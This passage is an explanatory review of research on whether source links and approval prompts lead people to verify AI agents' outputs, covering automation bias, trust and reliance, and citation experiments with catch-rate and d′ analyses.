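# Do Source Links and Approval Prompts Lead People to Check AI Agents?

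## What counts as checking an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, files or payments. Developers commonly give people two ways to catch an agent's mistakes. A source link is a citation or hyperlink in the agent's answer that points to the material the answer is based on. An approval prompt asks a person to accept or refuse an action before it runs. Neither helps much unless somebody checks. Checking, or verification, means comparing the answer or action with evidence in a way that could change the decision.

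Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department sends a finance employee a message saying that the cleaning contractor's invoice for €18,400 is due tomorrow under the contract. The word "contract" links to the signed document, which sets the fee at €14,800 on page 31. Below the message are two buttons, Approve and Refuse. If she presses Approve, the money leaves the account.

Companies already sell software of this kind. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes agents that read invoices, match them against purchase orders, execute payouts and request human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. Aion Agent, launched in November 2026, requires human input more often. According to AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026), a how-to guide for small businesses, someone with approval rights must sign in and approve every payment, and typing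 "yes" into the chat does not count as approval.

### The steps of a check

The link and the prompt can prevent the overpayment only if five things happen in order, and the employee may stop at any of them.

1. She notices the link or the prompt. If this is her thirtieth approval of the day, she may press the button before she has taken in which supplier it concerns.
2. She opens the evidence. She may instead see the link, take it as a sign that the agent has read the contract, and leave it alone.
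3. She reads the relevant part. The link opens at page 1 of a long PDF; the supplier's name is right, and she closes it.
4. She compares what she has read with the claim or action. She might find the payment clause, confirm that the due date is correct, and never set €18,400 against the fee.
5. She changes her decision if the two conflict. Or she sees €14,800, supposes that there must be an amendment she hasn't received, and approves.

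All five failures look identical in the payment records. Telling them apart requires observing more closely what the person did, as Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) were able to do in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Their 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. The aid diagnosed faults and carried out the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis, a step fairly similar to an approval prompt. The readings that could confirm or contradict a diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened.

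At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students confirmed it. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened every one but could not correctly recall what they had seen; three of these reported a normal nitrogen flow when it was much too low. One student knew the readings conflicted with the diagnosis but confirmed it anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Eleven people is a small sample, but in an earlier experiment in the same paper, 11 of the 18 participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong. A log showing that the employee opened the contract therefore confirms step 2 but not the later steps.

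The last step requires the power to act as well as attention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong. Intervening requires both the understanding to see the problem and the control to act on it. An employee who spots the wrong fee but has no authority to hold a payment on its due date cannot finish the check. Every step also takes time, and experiments with maze puzzles have shown that this affects whether people bother to check.

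### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Trust is a person's stated or felt belief that the system is right. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever the person says about trusting it. People often do one without the other. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. The finance employee can say in a survey that she is wary of the agent and still approve forty payments because the books close at six. A colleague who thinks the agent is excellent can still open every contract because the auditors insist on it.

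A questionnaire about trust may not show whether people check an agent's work. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice when they should. People can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

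People use an agent so that they can pay a sound invoice without redoing the agent's work, so reliance is not a fault in itself. Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Rubber-stamping means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal, whether or not the invoice is correct. An employee who rubber-stamps fifty sound invoices has not over-relied on the agent, but nobody will notice a problem until a faulty invoice arrives.

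### Four outcomes and three rates

An output is either sound or wrong, and the person either accepts it or refuses it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Employee approves | Employee refuses or corrects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice is sound | Correct payment | False alarm |
| Invoice is wrong | Missed error (overreliance) | Catch |

Three rates follow from the table. The approval rate is the share of all proposals, good and bad, that people approve. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful outputs that they refuse or correct. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that they refuse. If *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

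approval rate = (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) + *w*(1 − *c*).

The approval rate is the easiest of the three to collect, since any payment system records it, but it is also the least informative. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 invoices are wrong. An employee who checks perfectly refuses those 20 and has an approval rate of 98%. Another refuses 20 sound invoices because their layout looks odd, pays all the wrong ones, and also has an approval rate of 98%. A third approves everything and scores 100%, only two points more than the perfect checker. When errors are rare, the first term of the formula is much larger than the second, so the approval rate barely changes with the catch rate. Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported a similar figure, the share of decisions in which people agreed with the AI. They also criticize this figure because agreement alone doesn't show whether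 the AI was right.

The catch rate is harder to measure because somebody has to know which outputs were wrong. One way to know is to plant mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real items. Despite this difficulty, the catch rate is the one that bears on whether oversight works. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and an employee who opens many invoices but never catches a wrong one has no such impact.

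A high catch rate is not enough either, because refusing everything catches every error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem in signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of skill with AI, apply the same theory to checking. They measure how well a person tells wrong outputs from sound ones by

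*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. An employee who catches 80% of wrong invoices and refuses 10% of sound ones has a *d′* of about 2.1. One who catches the same 80% while refusing 60% of the sound ones has a *d′* of about 0.6; most of her catches come from refusing a lot. A test that scored only catches would rate the two as equals, and Peh and colleagues warn that it would reward suspicion.

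How readily a person should refuse is a separate question that depends on the stakes. In the standard result that Peh and colleagues use, the evidence needed before refusing rises with the ratio of sound to wrong items and falls as misses matter more. If 2% of invoices are wrong, that ratio is 49 to 1. If missing a wrong payment and needlessly holding a sound one matter equally, the employee should refuse only when what she sees is at least 49 times as likely if the invoice is wrong as if it is sound. If missing a wrong payment matters 49 times as much, she should refuse as soon as the evidence points to an error. On this account, habitual overreliance means requiring too much evidence before refusing, given the stakes.

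The table does not show why a correct payment was correct. The employee may have compared the invoice with the contract, or she may have approved the payment without checking and been lucky. To distinguish such cases, researchers in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, so that any change of mind was visible. The finance employee does not give her own answer first, because the agent's proposal is the first thing she sees.

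### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence, and concern about it is much older than AI agents. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) quotes an early definition from aviation research that describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

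Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments, a simulated-flight study, in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the design in detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an aid in a corner of the screen that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The students could check the aid by looking at another part of the same screen.

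Across 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six that needed a response. Failing to act because the aid gave no alert is an omission error. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments plainly contradicted. Following such an instruction is a commission error. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six (65%). Nearly a quarter followed all six, and one student followed none.

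The omission result is the stronger of the two, because both groups faced identical events and only one had the aid. The 65% who followed wrong instructions have no comparison group, because students without the aid received no instructions from it. Although the aid hurt performance when it was wrong, it helped enough when it was right that students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

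The students followed the aid into errors even though they underrated it. It was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave, but they guessed about 81%. Aviation Today (2000), reporting on the research, describes a similar gap between belief and behavior among professional pilots in a simulator. Virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they wrote afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka and her colleagues' explanations included a preference for the least mental effort and a tendency to treat the computer as a team member who shares the responsibility. The student data fit the second explanation to some extent, as those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

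A follow-up study in the same report tested remedies on 144 students. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions did not reduce commission errors, and neither did working in pairs. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions.

This research is old and concerned simple automation. The aid announced gauge readings and map positions to undergraduates earning course credit. It did not write explanations or cite contracts, so the 41% and the 65% are not estimates for a finance employee in 2026. Researchers still study automation bias, however. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of it, with a view to modern AI at work. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems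 to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say it is the only psychological bias the Act names. They doubt that awareness will do enough, because the design of a system and the setting in which people use it are among the causes.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. An employee who approves without opening the contract shows the weak form, which they compare to negligence. One who reads €14,800 in the contract and approves €18,400 anyway shows the strong form, which they regard as deference to the machine. The four students in Manzey's experiment who looked at every reading without properly taking any of it in don't fit neatly into either form. Both forms require that contrary evidence be available. If the link to the contract is broken and there is no other copy, approving may be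 careless, but it isn't automation bias.

### Two expectations about links and prompts

It is reasonable to expect source links and approval prompts to encourage checking. A link puts the contrary evidence one click away, so the employee does not have to search the contracts folder. A prompt holds the payment until she has had a chance to look, and lets her stop it. Gaube and colleagues note that people in many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against the risks of AI. If that confidence is justified, adding links and prompts should raise the catch rate.

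The rival expectation is that links and prompts replace checking. The employee sees a link and assumes the claim has support, and her manager sees an approval step and assumes she is reading the contracts. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks in its subtitle whether oversight is an effective remedy or a way to induce unwarranted trust. If it induces unwarranted trust, links and prompts should raise trust, and perhaps the approval rate, while the catch rate stays the same or falls. Both expectations predict that a satisfied employee will approve a correct invoice, so their predictions differ only when the invoice is wrong.

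## An experiment with random citations

One way to test whether people check source links is to attach links that have nothing to do with the answer. These irrelevant links should earn no extra trust if people open them and compare them with the answer, but they should raise trust nearly as much as good links if the sight of a link is enough to reassure people. Ding, Facciani and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame and the accounting firm Deloitte ran an experiment of this kind in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025).

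On March 13, 2024, the researchers recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant typed ten questions of their own into a search box. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers' website cut any longer than three sentences down to three. The participant then rated their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations with every answer. Each citation was a number in brackets, and holding the mouse pointer over it showed a web address. Of the people who saw citations, 110 got addresses relevant to the answer. The other 87 got addresses that the website had found for other participants' questions, so a person who asked how far away the moon is might have received the address of a page about tax returns.

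### Trust with relevant and random links

Answers without citations got an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five citations was well within chance. Ding and colleagues also ran a regression that adjusted for age, education, politics and other characteristics. Relevant citations added 0.39 points compared with no citations. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points below those with relevant ones and 0.13 points above answers without citations.

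The researchers conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random. Their evidence is weak, because they did not report a direct test of random citations against none. Judging by the standard errors they reported, the 0.13-point difference between the two has a standard error of about 0.09, so the true difference could easily be zero.

The 0.27-point gap in average rating between random and relevant citations is puzzling too. The two kinds looked the same unless a participant held the pointer over a number, which participants did for only about a tenth of the answers. When they did this with random citations, their average rating was 7.55, about half a point lower than for relevant citations. A half-point drop on a tenth of the answers lowers the overall average by only about 0.05 points, so most of the gap must have another cause. Chance differences between the groups of 87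 and 110 people are a likely one.

Chance matters more here than the paper's significance tests suggest. The analysis of variance counts 3,040 ratings as if 3,040 different people had given them, although each person gave about ten. Somebody who is generous with the first answer is likely to be generous with the other nine. If each person gives *m* ratings, and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, the correct standard error is larger by a factor of about

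√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With ten ratings each, the 0.39-point gain from relevant citations is no longer significant at the 5% level if *ρ* is above about 0.44, nor is the gap between relevant and random citations if *ρ* is above about 0.16. Ding and colleagues do not report *ρ*, but a larger experiment, described below, gives an idea of its size.

GPT-4 wrote each answer before the website looked for links. The website then searched Google for the text of the answer and attached the top results, so even a "relevant" link led to a page that resembled the answer, not one GPT-4 had used. The search also made answers with citations appear slightly later than those without, which may have raised or lowered their ratings. The researchers did not grade the answers, so it is unclear how much of the trust was deserved.

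### What counted as a check

The website recorded a check whenever a participant held the pointer over a citation number. By this measure, participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.77%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once in ten answers.

This is a generous definition. An address can show that a link is about something else, but not whether the page supports the answer. Some of the 193 were probably accidents, because a pointer can pass over a number on its way to the slider. Accidents are more likely with five numbers on the page, which may be why 59 of the 101 people with five citations recorded a check, compared with 24 of the 96 people with one. Curiosity about a longer list could also explain the difference. Either way, 9.77% is probably too high an estimate of how often people compared an answer with evidence.

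Ding and colleagues expected that people who found an irrelevant link would trust later answers less, but their trust did not fall. Answers with random citations that people had checked also scored about the same as answers with no citations (7.55 and 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance). People may have stopped giving the answer the small boost that a link brings, without marking it down further. They may also have glanced at the address without taking it in. And since they had chosen the questions themselves, some presumably knew the answer already and didn't need the link.

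### Trust as anti-monitoring

Ding and colleagues based the experiment on an idea from the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 work on trust, that trusting someone means giving up watching them. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car at the garage instead of staying to look over the mechanic's shoulder. The researchers call this trust as anti-monitoring. They predict that people should trust an answer more when they can check it, whether or not they do, and that the people who do check should be the ones who trust it less.

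If both predictions are right, a source link discourages the checking it is meant to support, because being able to check raises trust and trust makes people check less.

The higher ratings for answers with citations fit the first prediction, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that links just look scholarly. The researchers offer another, social proof, meaning that people take a link as a sign that somebody else stands behind the claim. The experiment has no condition that would separate these explanations, such as one in which people see a list of sources they cannot open.

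The second prediction held as a correlation. Lower-rated answers were more likely to have been checked, but participants gave their ratings after they had the chance to check, so it is unclear which caused which. Doubt may have led them to check, as the theory predicts, or what they saw may have lowered their ratings. It may also be that some people tend both to check more and to give lower ratings.

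The comparison between one citation and five helps a little to show whether doubt came before checking, because the researchers assigned the number of citations at random. The share of people who checked rose from 25% with one citation to 58% with five, but average trust did not fall. If checking did much to lower trust, the group with five citations should have given lower ratings, unless the extra links raised trust by about the same amount. The result makes it somewhat more likely that people checked because they already had doubts.

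A larger difficulty is that people have many reasons besides trust for not monitoring. The participants earned two dollars whatever they did, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Someone who skips the links because the question doesn't matter to them, or because they have nine more to answer, behaves the same way as someone who trusts the answer completely.

### A larger experiment with AI search

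Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested links on a much larger sample at almost the same time, between March 20 and April 2, 2024. Their 4,927 participants matched the US adult population in gender and ethnicity and roughly in age. Everyone read the same nine answers, taken from Google's AI search summaries, now called AI Overviews. The questions concerned public issues such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The answers had clickable links for 785 people and no links for 814. The rest saw other variations, such as colored highlighting of uncertain statements.

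Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and unbiased it was, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings. Links raised this average by 0.09 points and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. Both effects are very small. The gain in trust is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, while the gain from relevant citations in Ding's experiment was about a sixth.

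Li and Aral's main analysis also treated ratings by the same person as independent, but they added a test that largely deals with the problem. They shuffled the group assignments at random 500 times and counted how often this produced an effect as large as the real one. The *p*-value for the effect of links on trust rose from below 0.001 to 0.03, about what one would expect if *ρ* were 0.4. If ratings by the same person were as closely related in Ding's experiment, the effect of relevant citations would be borderline significant, and the difference between relevant and random citations would not be significant. Links still probably raise trust a little, since both experiments found effects in the same direction, but neither gives much reason to think that links raise it a lot.

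To test whether link quality mattered, Li and Aral made some of the links faulty. For five of the nine answers, they prepared a version with one broken link, and for two more, a version with one link to an irrelevant page. Each participant in the group with links saw three answers with a faulty link and four intact ones. A faulty link lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not significant.

Li and Aral conclude from this that links induce trust "even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken". That is roughly right for broken links, where their data are consistent with at most a small loss of trust. But they changed only one link in each answer, so nobody saw an answer whose links were all bad. For irrelevant links, the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be a loss of 0.14 points, more than the benefit of having links. Ding's experiment is a harsher test in this respect,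 because every link in the random condition was useless.

The remaining two answers were faulty when Google produced them, so Li and Aral left them as they were. The answer about how governments fight inflation included measures against *deflation*, such as cutting taxes and raising government spending, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". People could have spotted the mistake from that title, yet inflation was one of only three topics on which links significantly raised trust. This is one answer out of nine, and there was no corrected version to compare it with.

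People who saw links seemed to look around more, at least at first. They spent about six seconds longer on each page than people who saw no links, and most of that difference came in the first three tasks. Li and Aral therefore checked whether people noticed a bad link in the very first answer, and found no sign that they did. They also report that people with higher trust clicked more and spent less time. However, the click result is weak evidence about source links, because the count included every click on the page, even those needed to fill in the ratings.

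### How often people open the links

Participants in an experiment know that researchers want their opinion of an answer, which may make them more or less careful than usual. Browsing records avoid this problem. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) analyzes the browsing of 900 US adults who let the Pew Research Center record it in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches that month, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. Participants clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an Overview.

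The true figure may be somewhat higher. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three cited links, and they collected the Overviews in April, by which time Google may have changed some of the sources. They also found that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They couldn't tell from these records whether the Overview caused the difference, because the searches that produce an Overview differ from those that don't.

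In a more recent field experiment, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 US users install a browser extension in January 2026 and followed them for two weeks. For a random part of the group, the extension hid AI Overviews and moved everything else on the results page up, and almost nobody noticed. Among searches that triggered an Overview, 72% ended without a click to any outside website when the Overview was visible, compared with 54% when it was hidden. The effect came entirely from searches where the Overview was at the top of the page.

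Agarwal and Sen counted clicks anywhere on the page, not just on cited sources, so people opened a cited source in at most 28% of searches with an Overview, and probably in far fewer. The experiment does show that people given an AI answer with links visit fewer websites than people who get only the links. Publishers lose traffic as a result, and anyone checking the answer sees less that could contradict it.

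Not every search needs a check, though. A person who wants to know when a shop closes can reasonably read the answer and leave. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) cautions that clicking and leaving can each mean more than one thing.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, set a task that did call for checking. They asked 12 undergraduates to question nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and to judge whether the answers were accurate. The researchers did not mention the links. Hover and click rates for the links were below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction scores were still mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had rated as poor. Twelve students are too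 few to rank the systems, and the models date from July 2025. But if people seldom open links when their task is to judge accuracy, they are unlikely to open them more often when they just want an answer.

### What people say they do

Surveys give much higher figures. *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview* (Tobitt, 2025) reports a survey of 1,000 US adults in which 44% said they clicked on a website link "often" or every time after reading an Overview, and only 4.4% said they never did. The question covered any link on the page, so the results are better compared with the 8% of visits in which Pew's panel clicked on a search result than with the 1% for cited sources. The gap is still wide, and people probably remember the times they clicked better than the times they didn't.

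The research company Ipsos asked 1,000 people in the UK a similar question for a study by the publishers' trade body AOP. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one link to a media site in an answer. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot version of search. These figures measure intentions. The AOP's members have an interest in low figures, because they want to show that AI companies are taking their readers, but these are still many times higher than the 1% in Pew's records.

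Survey results also conflict on whether experience makes people more careful. Reeves reports that almost 40% of daily users of AI Mode finish their search without leaving it, compared with about a quarter of those who use it once a month. Jarboe (2026), in *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers*, reports the opposite pattern in figures from the market research company GWI, where 50% of daily users of AI Overviews click on the sources, against 14% of occasional users. The two products differ. Daily users also have more chances to click, so they can truthfully report clicking while ignoring nearly every link.

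The Ipsos survey is more useful on how trust in a source relates to clicking. Reeves (2026), in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, reports that 32% of people who completely trust the cited source would stop at the AI's answer, as would 35% of those who completely distrust it. The idea that trust reduces monitoring explains the first group but not the second, who should be the most likely to check. Perhaps they see no point in opening a page they wouldn't believe.

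The source's name also affected how much people trusted the answer. Trust in the answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the source and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. Judging an answer by its source makes sense if the source supports the answer, but people who read only the source's name can't tell whether it does.

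## An experiment with real sources and wrong answers

To learn whether source links help people catch mistakes, researchers can't rely on ratings of trust and need to show people answers known to be wrong, sometimes with links and sometimes without. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, and it provides some of the best evidence that source links can help.

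The first study was small and looked at what people go by when they use ChatGPT. In June 2024, 16 people answered three questions each while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 attempts, and participants accepted the mistake in nine of the 13. They then tried the same questions again with some suggested prompts, such as asking for sources. Over both rounds, participants gave a correct answer despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One of them had to work out how many grains of rice lie on the last square of a Go board if each square holds twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer at first but noticed the error after looking at the sources. In four of the 30 attempts in which people checked sources, however, they still ended up with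 ChatGPT's wrong answer.

### Eight kinds of answer

The main experiment followed in August 2024, with 308 US adults recruited through Prolific. Kim and colleagues registered their design and analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis later. Each participant answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with GPT-4o and taken its links from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

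The experiment varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three source links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, with questions randomly assigned to the combinations. Participants did not learn whether Theta's answers or their own were right.

One question was "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" The correct answer is no, because Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or 48%. In the simplest version, Theta said no in a single sentence. A second version added links to the CIA World Factbook and two statistics websites. A third added a paragraph giving the population figures but no links, and a fourth added both. Four more versions matched these, except that Theta said yes.

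Kim and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. They tested 32 on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly.

### What the sources changed

The last row of the table, calculated here from the first two, is *d′*, the measure of how well people tell wrong outputs from sound ones. Someone who guesses at random scores zero.

| | Answer only | Explanation only | Sources only | Explanation and sources |
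| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Opened a source (right answer) | – | – | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Opened a source (wrong answer) | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |
| Confidence in own final answer when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| *d′* | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

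When answers came without an explanation, adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. If the links had only made people more suspicious, agreement with right answers would have fallen too. The rise in agreement with right answers was not significant on its own, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers was (*p* = 0.002).

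Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the two columns with explanations are closer to ordinary use. In those columns, people agreed with wrong answers 76.9% of the time with sources and 82.8% without. This gap is smaller than the one without explanations, and it could be due to chance, based on a rough calculation from the percentages. Explanations alone raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

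Without sources, participants' *d′* scores were worse than chance because intuition misleads on these questions. Sources raised the scores only to just above chance, and more than two thirds of participants still went along with a wrong answer when they had the links.

When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, adding sources helped some participants avoid the error. But it also raised the group's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43, even though most of those answers were wrong, and the share who wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question fell from 65% to 47%.

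Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, Theta said yes and then gave the populations as 213 million and 430 million, the first about half the second. People could have noticed these contradictions without opening a link or searching a page. They still agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. The two groups of explanations concerned different questions, so the contradictions may not be the reason for the difference.

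### People who opened the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, 45 opened at least one every time they could, and the other 74 did so only some of the time. Overall, people opened a source for 26% of the answers that had them (318 of 1,232). Chapekis and colleagues found a much lower rate among Google users, who clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in roughly 1% of visits. Those users ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of pages without one.

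When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open any. This 13-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because Kim and colleagues assigned the links at random but let participants decide whether to open them. People who open links may be more careful, or may already have doubted that particular answer, and either would make them more likely to answer correctly whether or not they opened a source. The gap could also understate the effect, because someone who already knows the answer has no reason to click. To measure the effect of opening a source, an experiment would have to assign that at random too, for example by requiring a randomly chosen half of the participants to open one before answering.

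Opening the links probably doesn't fully explain the benefit. Averaged over answers with and without explanations, sources raised the catch rate from 19.5% to 27.4%. People opened a source for 25% of the wrong answers that had them. If links helped only when opened, opening one would have had to raise the catch rate for those answers from about 5% to 37% to produce the entire eight-point gain. It is hard to believe that the people who clicked would otherwise have caught so many fewer errors than everyone else. Chance may have inflated the gain, which has a margin of error of about five points, or links may have helped in some other way that the study did not detect.

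The 37.0% is also strikingly low. People still answered wrongly in 97 of the 154 cases in which they opened a source for a wrong answer. Clicking is only the second step of a check, and the study did not record what people read afterwards. They may have opened one of the three links and not found the fact they needed. The researchers had found the links for wrong answers by asking Perplexity why those answers were correct. Because it was searching for support for false claims, the pages it found, though real and relevant, may not have contradicted Theta very plainly.

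### How far the result carries

Kim and colleagues' sources tended to be accurate, although the researchers could not check every statement in them. Links in everyday use are less dependable. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) scored citations from ten AI models in 28 subject areas on whether the source suited the question and whether the answer reflected it faithfully. It found that up to 90% of users had encountered at least one misleading citation. Most links could still be sound, but a person who checks only occasionally can't know whether the one they opened is.

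Theta was wrong half the time, which affects which format looks best. Sources alone led to more correct answers than sources with an explanation when Theta was wrong (31.8% against 23.1%), but fewer when it was right (73.4% against 79.9%). If these percentages stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, sources alone would give more correct answers overall only if the AI were wrong more than about 43% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, people would get 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both. Someone who accepted every answer would get 90%. The percentages would probably change, since people have less reason to doubt a reliable system. But adding sources to an explanation helped slightly whether Theta was right or wrong, so the case for including them doesn't depend on a high error rate.

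Participants were not allowed to search the web, which may have made the links look more useful than they are, because they were the only evidence participants had. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that looking up more information online was the most common way to check an answer, ahead of reviewing the sources the AI provided. Outside the experiment, someone who distrusts Theta might ignore any links in its answer and search the web instead.

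The answers date from the summer of 2024, when GPT-4o gave no sources for any of these questions, even with web browsing turned on, so the researchers had to take links from Perplexity. A year later, all nine AI systems that Ouyang and Narechania examined put references in the text of their answers. People who regularly see links may treat them differently from people who are new to them. The participants also had nothing to lose by answering wrongly, since they earned $3.75 either way.

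### Reassurance and evidence

These results are compatible with the finding that irrelevant links also raise trust. The experiments with random and faulty links measured how people rated an answer, while Kim and colleagues also measured whether people accepted a wrong one, and the two can move in opposite directions. When a wrong answer came without an explanation in their experiment, sources raised participants' rating of how well Theta had justified it from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7 but lowered the share of people who agreed with it.

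A link can therefore make an answer look better supported, even if the link is bad or nobody clicks it. It can also give people evidence that contradicts the answer, but only if the source is sound and they use it. With good sources, the second effect outweighed the first for wrong answers. Random links would have only the first effect. Kim and colleagues warn that junk links could do harm by making a response look more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

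Sources may add little reassurance when the answer already has an explanation. For wrong answers with explanations, people rated the justification nearly the same with sources as without (5.44 and 5.51). Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answer about houseplants, physics or a blood pressure drug. Small source icons under the answer made no significant difference to how accurate people thought it was, but nobody could open the sources from a screenshot. People rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones (3.63 and 3.78 out of 5), and one of the wrong answers recommended a starting dose five times too high.

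### Designing links that people use

Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, but they did not test this order. Their participants opened sources for about 24% of answers with an explanation and 28% of answers without one. That difference could be due to chance, but people who have read a good explanation may plausibly feel less need to look further. Ouyang and Narechania found that two systems, including Claude, already put references before the answer in July 2025. In their small study, ChatGPT still had the highest click rate, although it put references inside the answer.

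Two experiments on writing short essays come close to a test. The first, *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), compared four layouts for sources: a closed list above the answer, cards that pop up when the pointer is over a citation, a list of cards below the answer, and a sidebar with each card next to the matching text. Some of the 394 participants saw no sources. Those with visible cards hovered over them about 25 times each. People seldom clicked in any layout, averaging from 0.32 clicks each with the pop-up cards to 0.85 with the closed list.

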